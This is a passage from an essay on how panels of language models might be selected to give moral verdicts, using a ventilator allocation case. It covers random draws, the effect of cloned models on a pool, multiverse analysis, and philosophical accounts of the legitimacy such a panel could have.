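| 50 | 1,000 | 14 points |
| 200 | 4,000 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 3 points |
| 2,400 | 48,000 | 2 points |
| All 15,504 | 310,080 | None from sampling |

With 200 panels, the designer would usually get an estimate between 53% and 67%, which is enough to show that the lottery rule has a majority. If the true share were 52%, the designer would need about 2,400 panels to distinguish it from an even split. The designer can also pick a random speaking order and wording for each panel, so that the same 200 debates estimate the share across all the combinations.

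Some of the variation between panels is noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged which of two models had answered better on 500 prompts. Repeating the same test moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. In an earlier part of the study, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash barely moved the overall score but changed 38.3% of outcomes, about twice as many as a repeat with GPT-4.1.

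A 60% share could therefore arise because 60% of panels always favour the lottery rule and the rest always oppose it, so that the verdict depends on the members. It could also arise because every panel favours the rule in 60% of runs, and then the members make no difference. The designer can tell these cases apart by running each sampled panel twice. Two runs of the same panel would never disagree in the first case and would disagree 48% of the time in the second. Comparing two different panels would not separate the cases, because they would disagree 48% of the time in both.

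Publishing several results may also help readers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, showed 48 people data analyses that an AI agent had produced. People who saw one extreme result relied on it more than people who saw it among several, and the second group ended with beliefs closer to the median result. Showing nine results helped little more than showing three. A designer could perhaps publish the overall share with transcripts from a few panels that reached different verdicts.

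### Varying the assumptions

Running many panels shows how often the verdict changes, but not which moral assumption the panels disagree about. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to open-ended questions by varying the assumptions behind an answer. The system breaks a question such as "Should we fear death?" into a tree of decisions. A reader might first choose between analysing the concept of fear and starting from the experience of facing death, then decide whether to treat death as annihilation or a transition. Each path through the tree ends in a different answer. The philosophy trees contain an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers.

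A model then checks the tree. In one check, it tries to propose a plausible option that the tree lacks. In another, it looks for options that overlap. A philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet each helped set the standards for their own field, and the checks matched the experts' verdicts on new test cases 91% of the time.

Five students used ChatGPT to write short philosophy essays, then explored a tree and revised their essays. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one reorganised the essay, and one only added open questions. The whole study had 15 participants in three fields. Nobody had a second session with ChatGPT for comparison, so the extra time may explain some of the revisions.

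In the ventilator case, a tree could branch on whether taking a ventilator from a patient is morally the same as never providing one, and on whether survival scores treat disabled people unfairly. A reader could then see which assumptions lead to each rule, which is more useful than a percentage when a panel is meant to find arguments.

However, the number of paths leading to an answer is not evidence for it. If 90 paths ended in the lottery rule and 50 in reallocation, the system might have divided one side's assumptions more finely. The tree also still depends on the choice of model. Ye and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to write the trees and to check them, so the check could fail to catch an option that the model left out.

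### How the choice moves to the pool

A designer who draws lots or runs every panel still chooses which models are in the pool. Suppose someone adds four clones of a model on the minority side, turning the 11 to 9 split into 11 to 13. Of the 42,504 possible panels of five, 12,870 now contain exactly three of the 11 models that used to be the majority, 4,290 contain four, and 462 contain five. Those 11 models therefore hold a majority on 17,622 panels, or 41%, down from 60%. The random draw is as fair as before and each original model gives the same answer, but most panels now reach the opposite verdict.

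Two clones would have produced an even split, and three would have reversed the majority. When the pool splits 15 to 5, a reversal takes 11 clones. A designer could report the number of clones needed for a reversal along with the result, since it shows how easily the composition of the pool could have changed the outcome.

Clones can enter the pool without anyone cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic each made six of the 20 models that Thomas and colleagues tested, and Google and xAI each made four. A lottery over that pool would give companies that release models more often a better chance of a seat.

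Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12. He nominated his opponent's best friend to split her vote, and won with 13 votes to his opponent's 12 and the friend's 11. He calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or tied with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the group wins, or whether one of the clones does.

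Tideman also points out that breaking a tie by giving each tied candidate an equal chance favours clones, because each copy gets its own chance. He proposes drawing a voter at random and letting that voter's preferences break the tie, so that extra candidates bring no advantage.

The analogy with panels is imperfect, because a model that wins a seat then votes. In an election, two citizens who always agree should still have two votes, since each has a claim to take part. But a model is on the panel for the evidence or viewpoint it contributes, and an exact copy adds neither. So it still seems that adding a copy of a model already in the pool should not change how often each verdict comes up.

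### Repairing the pool

The simplest fix is to give each developer one entry. This assumes that models from the same company are near-copies and that models from different companies are not. Kohli's results showed that company names are a poor guide to how similar models are, and a start-up can lightly retrain another company's open model and enter it under its own name. The designer must also choose which release represents each company, and keeping only the newest reversed the majority on one of Mitic and colleagues' dilemmas.

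Giving each lineage one entry would undo the effect of the start-up's clones. If the four clones share an entry with the original model, the pool returns to 11 to 9 and the share to 60%. But someone has to trace each model's ancestry, and developers rarely disclose enough about training to settle difficult cases, such as a model trained partly on a competitor's output. The rule also assumes that related models have the same moral views.

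A third repair weights each model by its similarity to the others, using one of the measures already described. For example, a model's weight could be one divided by the sum of its similarities to every model in the pool, including itself. Five identical models that resemble no others would each get a fifth of an entry. Two models with a similarity of 0.5 to each other and none to the rest would each get two-thirds of an entry, or 1.33 between them. If the designer draws a panel with these weights, they also have to lower the weights of a chosen model's clones after each draw, or the panel could include several copies of the same model.

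This approach avoids relying on company names, but it assumes the designer has measured the right kind of similarity. The designer shouldn't weight models by whether they agree on the dilemma itself, because the 11 models on one side would share one entry and the nine on the other side would share another, and every split would become a tie, even 18 to 2. As when choosing models for their disagreement, the designer has to measure agreement on other dilemmas, and models that agree because they are all correct will still lose weight.

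*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses weights for a related purpose, to stop near-identical answers from distorting what a model learns from human preferences. It leaves open how grouping the answers differently would affect the results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) notes that a majority vote assumes every model deserves equal weight. It suggests giving more weight to models that perform better on labelled examples, but a moral panel has no agreed labels.

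### Who decides which panels count

Thomas and colleagues object that multiverse analysis can't prevent p-hacking, because the researcher chooses which checks to run and report. A result that holds up across the chosen analyses may fail across the rest. Similarly, a panel designer could run ten pools and publish only the three that agree. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that AI could make this easier by producing many results for a researcher to choose from.

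Random sampling answers part of the objection. If a designer publishes the pool and then draws 200 panels from it at random, nobody has hand-picked those panels, and the margin of error applies to every panel the pool allows, though not to panels from other pools.

Including every option doesn't solve the problem either. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that weak options can swamp good ones. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is always better than the other, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified. They cite a study of teenagers' well-being and technology use that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires, many of them very unreliable.

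The same thing can happen to a pool of models. Suppose 14 of the 20 models are competent and six are faulty. Ten of the competent models favour the lottery rule, but only one of the faulty ones does. The whole pool favours the rule by 11 to 9, and so do 60% of panels. Without the faulty models, 91% would. But a designer who wanted to report 91% could also call six competent models faulty because most of them opposed the rule.

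Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting the options before running any analysis. If there is good reason to think two options are equally suitable, the analysis should include both. If one is clearly better, the other should be left out. If nobody knows, researchers can run both but should treat the result as exploratory. For a panel, a designer could exclude a model that chooses answers by their position. The designer will often be unsure whether a model with unusual moral views belongs in the pool, and should then show the results with and without it.

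Other people can make these judgments. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that Heyman and colleagues suggest having independent raters decide which options are equivalent. Supporters of each ventilator rule could also agree on the pool, as they could on a commitment to future models. A list drawn up in advance can still miss choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* describes a study of AI data analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recorded decisions fell outside the researchers' categories.

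Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering the combinations, because selecting them gives the researcher another degree of freedom. If the models are already public, preregistration has the weakness described earlier. Publishing every model's answer helps more when the panel only votes than when it debates, because critics can recalculate a vote for any pool they prefer but would have to run new panels for a debate.

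### How to read agreement across panels

Panels can agree with each other more than the models they are drawn from do, because a majority vote amplifies the pool's majority, and larger panels amplify it more. The table shows the share of possible panels that return the pool's majority view when the members vote without debate.

| Seats | Pool split 11 to 9 | Pool split 15 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 75% |
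| 5 | 60% | 93% |
| 11 | 69% | 100% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% |

A designer could make a closely divided pool look unanimous by giving each panel 19 seats. The panels would agree because they had almost the same members, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. Any report of agreement should therefore include the number of seats and, where possible, how each model voted.

If 95% of five-member panels reach the same answer to a yes-or-no question, a reader may conclude that the choice of members from this pool hardly matters. In a simple majority vote, this would mean that 15 or 16 of the 20 models agreed. A designer could still have found one of the few panels that dissent, so the result also helps readers recognise a suspicious choice.

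When there are two options, 60% agreement means the pool leans slightly towards one, and a single panel's verdict is weak evidence of that lean. An honest writer would report that the models are divided. At 50%, the panels give no reason to favour either option, and anyone who publishes just one panel has let selection or chance decide. With four options, as in the ventilator case, 50% could be a clear lead if the other three rules had about 17% each.

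Even unanimous agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is true. Suppose 20 models give the same answer, each is right 70% of the time, and the two possible answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the models were independent, the odds that they were right would be about 23 million to one. If they carried only as much information as two independent voters, which is roughly what Li and colleagues found for 32 models on language questions, the odds would be about five to one. On another measure, based on how closely a panel matches the spread of human answers, those 32 models scored 94% to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar models would. Running thousands of panels doesn't help, because they all draw on the same models.

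The 70% is also an assumption, and on a moral question a shared bias could make the models wrong more often than not. Models can improve together and still share some mistakes. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, with and without a procedure for looking up information. With the procedure, the share of questions that a large majority of models answered correctly rose from 50% to 72%, but the share that few models answered correctly also rose, from 9% to 11%.

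### Applying the four tests

A lottery can justify not hand-picking the panel's members, but it gives no reason to think that the members drawn are suited to the question. That reason has to come from the rule that decides which models enter the pool. Running many panels is more relevant, because it measures how much the verdict depends on the designer's choice of models.

A lottery selects one panel once the designer has fixed the pool, the number of seats and the source of random numbers. Running many panels produces a distribution of verdicts, so a hospital that needs one answer must also have a rule for deriving it from that distribution. The obvious rule is to adopt the verdict that most panels reach. If the panels vote on two options without debate, this rule always gives the pool's majority view, which the hospital could have found by polling every model in the pool.

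Both methods can be applied before anyone knows the verdict, provided the designer didn't choose the pool with the models' votes in mind. A pool of unreleased models, or one that people with opposing views have agreed on, would protect against this better than a public draw alone.

Drawing a single panel by lot is unstable, because a second draw from the same pool could reverse the verdict. The distribution of verdicts across many panels is more stable. Adding one minority model to the 11 to 9 pool lowers the majority's share of panel verdicts from 60% to 55%, but the majority still leads. Adding enough clones can still reverse the lead, so the method passes this test only if the pool has a rule for handling clones or the majority is too large for a few additions to matter.

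## Whether any selection rule gives the panel's verdict legitimacy

Suppose a hospital chooses a panel of five language models by public lottery, publishes every vote and adopts the rule the panel recommends for allocating ventilators. A patient who loses a ventilator under that rule could accept that nobody rigged the panel and still ask why language models should have a say in her treatment. She is asking about legitimacy, which means she wants a reason to accept a decision she thinks is wrong. Evidence that the models were capable or varied may not give her one.

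### Being right, being careful and having the right to decide

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* gives the example of Marc, who is choosing a charity to give his money to. A panel of models might know more than Marc about which charities are effective, and might compare them more carefully. It would still be wrong to send his money to the panel's choice against his will. Marc's decision is legitimate because the money is his, even if he picks a mediocre charity after five minutes' thought.

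Deliberating well doesn't give a small group the right to decide a matter. The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that being deliberative and being democratic are different properties, so a commitment to one may conflict with a commitment to the other.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that even if one religion is true, its followers are not entitled to rule people who doubt it. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies the same reasoning to the idea that economists should get extra votes because they know best. He argues that this idea fails if some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best.

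Estlund argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which don't include, for example, those of people who think their own race should rule the others. He acknowledges that if some people know what everyone ought to do, that seems a strong reason to give them the power to see it done, but he thinks such a justification must still meet this standard. Reasonable people doubt that language models are moral experts, so on Estlund's view a high score on a moral benchmark would not entitle a panel to decide anything.

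### What could make a verdict legitimate

Philosophers disagree about what gives someone the right to decide. One answer is that the right comes from a fair procedure among the people the decision binds. Joshua Cohen (1989) developed an influential version of this answer in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes his description of citizens who regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that those institutions make free public deliberation possible. A citizen who loses can accept the result because she took part as an equal and heard the other side's reasons. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, add that voting is transparent, since everyone understands a majority vote and the losers can see that they lost.

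A panel's members can also take part as equals, with the same number of turns and one vote each. But the verdict does not bind them, and none of them will ever need a ventilator. If five strangers in another town hold an exemplary discussion of two neighbours' quarrel about a fence and then vote on it, the strangers' fairness to one another gives neither neighbour a reason to accept the result.

Estlund doubts that fairness is enough, even among the people a decision binds. Flipping a coin is perfectly fair, since everyone equally lacks influence over the outcome, and it is much cheaper than an election, but hardly anyone would accept laws made that way.

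Legitimacy can also come from authorisation. A doctor may know best which operation a patient needs, but Estlund says the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. A patient could similarly agree to let a panel of models choose between two treatments for her. A ventilator rule is harder to authorise this way, because it binds all 58 patients in Zohny's case and some of them might refuse consent.

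Governments face the same difficulty, since most people have never consented to them. Estlund proposes that authority can rest on "normative consent", meaning that if it would have been wrong for someone to refuse consent, the authority holds as though they had agreed. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse a well-designed jury system in a society that had no criminal courts. It might also be wrong for a patient to refuse every method of allocating ventilators during a shortage. But it would hardly be wrong for a patient to reject the panel if they offered to accept a committee of clinicians and patients' representatives instead.

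Estlund's own account of legitimacy also relies on a procedure's tendency to reach good decisions. His model is the jury trial. Even when a properly conducted trial reaches the wrong verdict, private citizens have a duty not to punish a guilty defendant it acquitted, and the jailer has a duty not to release an innocent one it convicted. Verdicts create these duties partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to convict only the guilty. People would have little reason to respect verdicts that juries reached at random.

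A tendency to reach correct verdicts is the most promising source of legitimacy for a panel, because the tendency need only be modest. Current models could probably do better than chance on many moral questions. But Estlund defends democracy as the most reliable of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept. By that standard, a panel would have to be acceptable to all those points of view and more reliable than the other acceptable procedures. Suppose a panel would choose the better policy 80% of the time and a hospital committee 70% of the time. If reasonable patients can doubt the panel's figure and there is no agreed way to check it, the committee has the stronger claim to decide, even though it is less reliable. An accepted test of moral judgment could change this, but the tests tried so far depend on disputed moral assumptions.

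### Letting the models choose the panel

If a designer let models elect the panel to avoid responsibility for its membership, the designer would still have to decide which models could vote. Democratic theorists have long discussed a similar difficulty, the boundary problem. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A referendum on a settlement could include only voters in Northern Ireland, or the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well, and committed democrats could disagree about which is right. They can't settle the disagreement by voting, because they would first have to agree on who could vote.

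Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve the problem of who belongs to the deciding group, because a democratic procedure presupposes a group to carry it out. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, draws on Whelan and Robert Goodin to explain the resulting regress. If a second body decides who belongs to the first, someone must decide who belongs to the second, and so on.

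The earlier pool of 20 models, which splits 11 to 9, illustrates the regress for a panel. Five models act as electors and fill each of the panel's five seats by majority vote, and each elector prefers models that share its view. If at least three electors come from the 11, they choose a panel entirely from the 11. Otherwise they choose one entirely from the nine. Either panel would re-elect itself, so the designer learns nothing by asking its members whether they approve of it. About 60% of the possible groups of electors lead to the pool's majority view and 40% to the opposite one, the same shares as when the designer picks the panel directly. The only change is that the final panel is now unanimous. If all 20 models voted, the 11 would control the result, but someone still had to choose those 20 for the pool.

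The regress would matter little if every possible group of electors produced the same verdict. The patient could no longer complain that the choice of electors had decided her case, though she could still ask why any of them should decide it.

One response, held by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that a group may define itself however it likes. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes Robert Dahl's objection that late 18th-century Britain, where only one adult in 20 could vote, would then arguably count as a democracy. Song thinks Whelan's conclusion follows only if democracy is just a procedure. She takes up Goodin's suggestion to look for a connection between how a democracy makes decisions and who should take part. If the reason for voting is that people are equals, that reason also bears on who should have a vote.

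Arrhenius similarly distinguishes democracy as a method from democracy as an ideal. The method needs an existing group, but the ideal can help us judge whether that group is the right one. The same approach could stop the regress for a panel, provided some ideal gave models a claim to take part.

### Why the main answers name people

Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle, that the people relevantly affected by a decision should have some influence over it. In his example, the US government must choose between testing a nuclear weapon over Nevada, where fallout would harm Americans, and testing it near the border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they will probably choose the border. The principle explains what is wrong with that vote, which excludes the Mexicans the fallout would affect. In the ventilator case, the principle would give influence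 to patients, their families and hospital staff, and perhaps everyone in England who might one day need a ventilator. Goodin has argued that, taken to its limit, the principle would give practically everyone in the world a say in every decision.

Miller objects that having a lot at stake doesn't always give someone a right to take part. A hiring decision matters greatly to the applicants, and the selection committee should consider each of them fairly, but nobody thinks the applicants should sit on it. He finds the all-subjected principle more plausible in general, though not a complete solution. It gives a say to the people who must obey a body's decisions, because a body with power over their lives could otherwise dominate them. For a ventilator rule, these people would be the patients whose treatment it determines and the staff who must follow it.

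The reasons behind both principles do not extend to models on a ventilator panel. A model can't die from a ventilator shortage, and it doesn't risk domination by the rule. Even if models have goals that a decision can help or hinder, that doesn't give them a claim to a vote, since a virus also behaves as if it had goals and has no such claim. The interests that matter here usually depend on having a mind, such as an interest in avoiding pain or in following a plan for one's life. It is disputed whether any model has such interests. If one did, it might have a claim to take part in decisions about models, such as whether to delete them, but this would not give it a say over ventilators.

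Miller's hiring example offers defenders of panels a reply. If patients have a claim only to fair consideration, a panel might satisfy it by weighing their interests carefully, without seating any patients. But a selection committee can appoint someone because the university gave it that power, and the panel would also need to get its power from somewhere.

Valentini distinguishes who should decide, how they should decide, and what the decision should be. When Marc gives to charity, for example, he should decide where his money goes, he should do so by comparing what the charities achieve, and several of them would be good choices. In her view, decision-makers can often use the all-affected principle to work out whose interests to consider, which is part of how they should decide. The panel would need the principle to settle who should decide, and she argues that no general principle does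 this, because the answer depends on the purpose of the practice and on local circumstances. University teachers set their own exams because this tends to produce good exams, while a department might reasonably hire a new colleague by a vote of all its members, through a committee, or with the help of outside experts.

If a hospital board consults a panel and then makes its own decision, the panel has to be useful but doesn't need authority over patients. If the panel's verdict takes effect automatically, the models are making the decision, and the hospital owes patients a justification for that. Valentini's view leaves more room for such a justification than Estlund's does. A university could perhaps let a reliable panel set exam questions, because the whole point of that practice is to get good results. But a rule for allocating ventilators also has to be one that patients and their families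 can accept when it goes against them.

### Random selection among citizens and among models

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who study a public issue together and make recommendations. According to Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), organisers typically choose members by stratified random selection, drawing at random within categories such as age and sex so that the assembly resembles the population.

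If a city has 100,000 adults and an assembly has 100 seats, a simple draw gives each adult a 1 in 1,000 chance of a seat. No adult has a better claim than any other, and they can't all sit, so an equal chance respects their equal claims. The draw also tends to produce a group whose views roughly match the city's, with an error that statisticians can estimate.

A designer can draw a panel of five from 20 models so that each has a 1 in 4 chance of a seat, but the models have no evident claim to an equal chance. An organiser who secretly removed a woman's name from the draw for a citizens' assembly would wrong her. Leaving out Qwen might make the panel worse or annoy its developer, Alibaba, but it would not wrong Qwen. A panel drawn this way also would not resemble a population that anyone needs to represent.

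Flechtner writes that for groups of models "random selection is not an option", because models learn from overlapping texts and so start with similar views. Choosing models by lottery can still prevent hand-picking, but it can't add views that are missing from the pool.

### Tests of simulated deliberation

Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five models, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. In two-thirds of the runs, the models took surveys before and after discussing the topic for two rounds. In the rest, they took the same surveys without any discussion. The discussions seemed good, averaging 2.94 on an automated scale from 0 to 4 that rewards justification and respect, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll.

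The models' views varied much less than people's. At the start, the average distance between two members' survey answers was about 6.5 for models and 18.8 for people. Groups that mixed model families from different companies reached about 9.5, still only about half the distance among people.

Flechtner also measured whether discussion led members to a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the policies. For each pair of members, the measure compares how similarly they rate the considerations with how similarly they rank the policies. A pair scores badly if they agree about the considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders, but can score well if they disagree about both, because their disagreement about policy reflects their disagreement about the considerations.

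Discussion raised this score by 0.099 in the human assemblies, but by only 0.029 among models whose instructions described good deliberation. The largest gain was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The score fell on healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner suggests that the models may already share an understanding that people have to build through discussion. If so, they had less to gain, and the small improvement is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems.

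In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models personas based on real participants' answers. This raised the initial distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but discussion still did not improve the score. Adding variety is therefore not enough to give a panel the benefits of an assembly, although the pilot covered only three topics and two models.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether models can stand in for a particular public. They gave six models 640 Korean personas and asked eight policy questions from national surveys. The personas' answers differed from those of matching groups of real people by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

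Jang and colleagues then simulated a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. After a three-day session, 59.2% of the participants who took a side wanted to resume. For each of the six models, the researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records and had them debate in groups of six. With every model, most agents that took a side ended up in favour of halting construction, the opposite of the poll's result, and support for resuming ranged from 31% to 49%.

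Each agent was given only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and it read short summaries where the real participants had presentations and moderated sessions. Better profiles might bring the results closer to those of the real participants, but they would have to come from surveying the public that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the agents were deliberating at all. In debates between Korean personas run on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, 35% to 50% of agents changed sides. The researchers repeated the debates with each agent able to see only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as in the original debates, so much of the apparent persuasion did not require other agents' contributions. However, each of these groups consisted of copies of one model. In Sachdeva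 and van Nuenen's mixed panels, other members' verdicts strongly affected GPT-4.1 when it spoke after them.

Both studies mainly count against panels that claim to represent a public or to replace its deliberation. Lazar and Manuali's objection would apply even to an accurate simulation. They ask what reason people on the losing side have to accept a verdict that a language model produced from everyone's views, when nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce the steps. A panel that ends in a vote does slightly better, since anyone can count the votes. But nobody can fully check why each model voted as it did, and the designer chose which models vote.

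Lazar and Manuali also argue that deliberation among AI agents leaves out much of what makes democratic politics work. Human opponents have a motive to uncover inconvenient information, and citizens sometimes change their minds by meeting people they disagree with. Lazar and Manuali would keep models out of formal democratic decisions but use them to strengthen the informal public debate in which people seek information and hold leaders to account.

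### Letting people authorise the panel

The best reply to these objections is that, although the models have no authority of their own, people who do could adopt a selection rule and agree to abide by the panel's verdict, much as two companies can agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. An elected council could adopt the rule, or a citizens' assembly could write it. This is compatible with Estlund's question "What makes you boss?", which he says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) is not rhetorical and can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

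Someone would still have to decide which people may authorise the panel, so the boundary problem returns. But the problem now concerns people, so the all-affected and all-subjected principles at least apply, and existing institutions offer a starting point.

The authorisation would also have limits. Miller distinguishes the people who make a decision from the people it applies to and the issues it covers. Patients' representatives who accept a panel for ventilators in England have not accepted it for Scotland, or for kidney transplants. The models also change, so if a hospital board approves "the newest model from each of five developers", next year's panel may contain five models that nobody on the board has tried. The board should therefore be able to review the panel and withdraw its approval. Lazar and Manuali treat this kind of control as part of holding people accountable when they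 exercise power on others' behalf.

Affected groups could instead choose the models. For example, organisations for patients, disabled people, nurses, doctors and hospital managers could each fill one seat. But if every group tests the models first and picks one that shares its view, the panel will vote as the groups would have voted themselves. Whoever decided how many seats each group got may then have decided the result.

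Two rival groups could avoid this by taking turns to remove models from the pool, somewhat as lawyers can reject potential jurors. For example, 11 models in the pool of 20 favour the lottery rule for ventilators and nine favour reallocation. The groups must remove 15 models to leave five, so whichever goes first removes eight and the other removes seven. Each group knows how the models vote and removes those that favour the other group's rule.

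| Group that goes first | Models left for the lottery rule | Models left for reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the lottery rule | 4 | 1 |
| Supporters of reallocation | 3 | 2 |

The pool's majority wins either way, so neither group can steer the panel to the minority verdict, though a designer acting alone could. Both groups have also helped choose the members. But the result depends on the pool, and adding four clones to the minority's nine models would reverse the verdict. The groups would therefore have to agree on the pool before they began choosing members.

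Nasi (2026) argues in *When is AI democratic?* that AI is democratic when it helps redistribute power and make power relations more symmetrical, not when it centralises power. By that standard, it matters whether patients' groups can reject a model or can only endorse a list the hospital has drawn up.

Even genuine authorisation does not show that a panel is good. A council could legitimately adopt a rule that seats the first five models in alphabetical order, and the verdict would still be poor evidence about how ventilators should be used. Authorisation helps most when several selection rules are about equally good and their panels might disagree. The hospital could then tell the patient that the people entitled to choose between the rules had chosen this one.

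### Moral inquiry without legitimacy

Some readers will think this discussion asks too much of a panel, because moral inquiry needs good arguments and nobody needs permission to make one. A philosopher who publishes an argument against withdrawing ventilators doesn't first ask the patients for consent. Estlund likewise holds that although laws need a widely acceptable justification, we may each use whatever sources and methods we think best to form our own views about justice.

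This is convincing when a panel offers arguments, because readers can examine them regardless of who chose the models. Jang and colleagues think simulated deliberation may be better used to bring out arguments, though they had no benchmark for testing how well it represents people's actual arguments. Readers can't examine a bare verdict in the same way, so they have to rely on the panel. Even then, someone who treats the verdict as evidence needs to know whether the panel is reliable, and legitimacy starts to matter when the verdict is meant to settle something for other people.

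Advice can turn into a decision without anyone announcing it. If a hospital board calls its panel advisory but adopts every verdict without reading the reasons, the panel's verdicts are effectively decisions. The board could guard against this by writing its own reasons for each decision and answering to patients for them.

### How the selection rules compare

The table applies the three sources of legitimacy to each selection rule, assuming that nobody has authorised the rule.

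| Selection rule | Fair procedure among the people bound | Authorisation by them | Tendency to reach good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent training cultures | Seats no member of any culture | None, and a model may not share the public's views | May add views that others miss |
| Choose the most capable models | Gives patients no part | None, since ability does not confer authority | The most direct attempt, but moral tests are disputed |
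| Choose the models that disagree most | Gives patients no part | None | Reduces shared errors on factual questions |
| Fix the panel in advance | Stops the designer from picking the winner | None, but offers people a definite rule to approve | Adds nothing by itself |
| Draw the panel by lot | Gives equal chances to models, not to people | None, but rival groups could agree to it | Adds nothing by itself |
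| Run many panels | Shows the losing side how much depended on membership | None | Measures sensitivity to membership, not accuracy |

The gaps in this table hardly matter if the panel is meant to find arguments, and the case for choosing models that differ still holds. If the panel's verdict is meant to count as evidence, only the last column matters, and it supports choosing competent models that make different mistakes.

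A panel that issues recommendations for others to accept needs legitimacy as well as reliability, and no rule for choosing its models can provide legitimacy unless people adopt that rule. Rules that fix the panel in advance or draw it by lot have an advantage because supporters of different ventilator policies could agree to them without conceding anything about ventilators. A rule that seats the most capable moral reasoners would be harder to agree on, since each side would want a test that favoured its own view.

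How much authorisation a panel needs also depends on what its verdict can do to people. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more when the state uses its coercive power than when setting conversational norms for chatbots. A company could reasonably use a panel to choose its assistant's tone without consulting the public. A court would need legal authority to let a panel pass criminal sentences, and defendants would need a way to challenge both the sentence and the choice of models.
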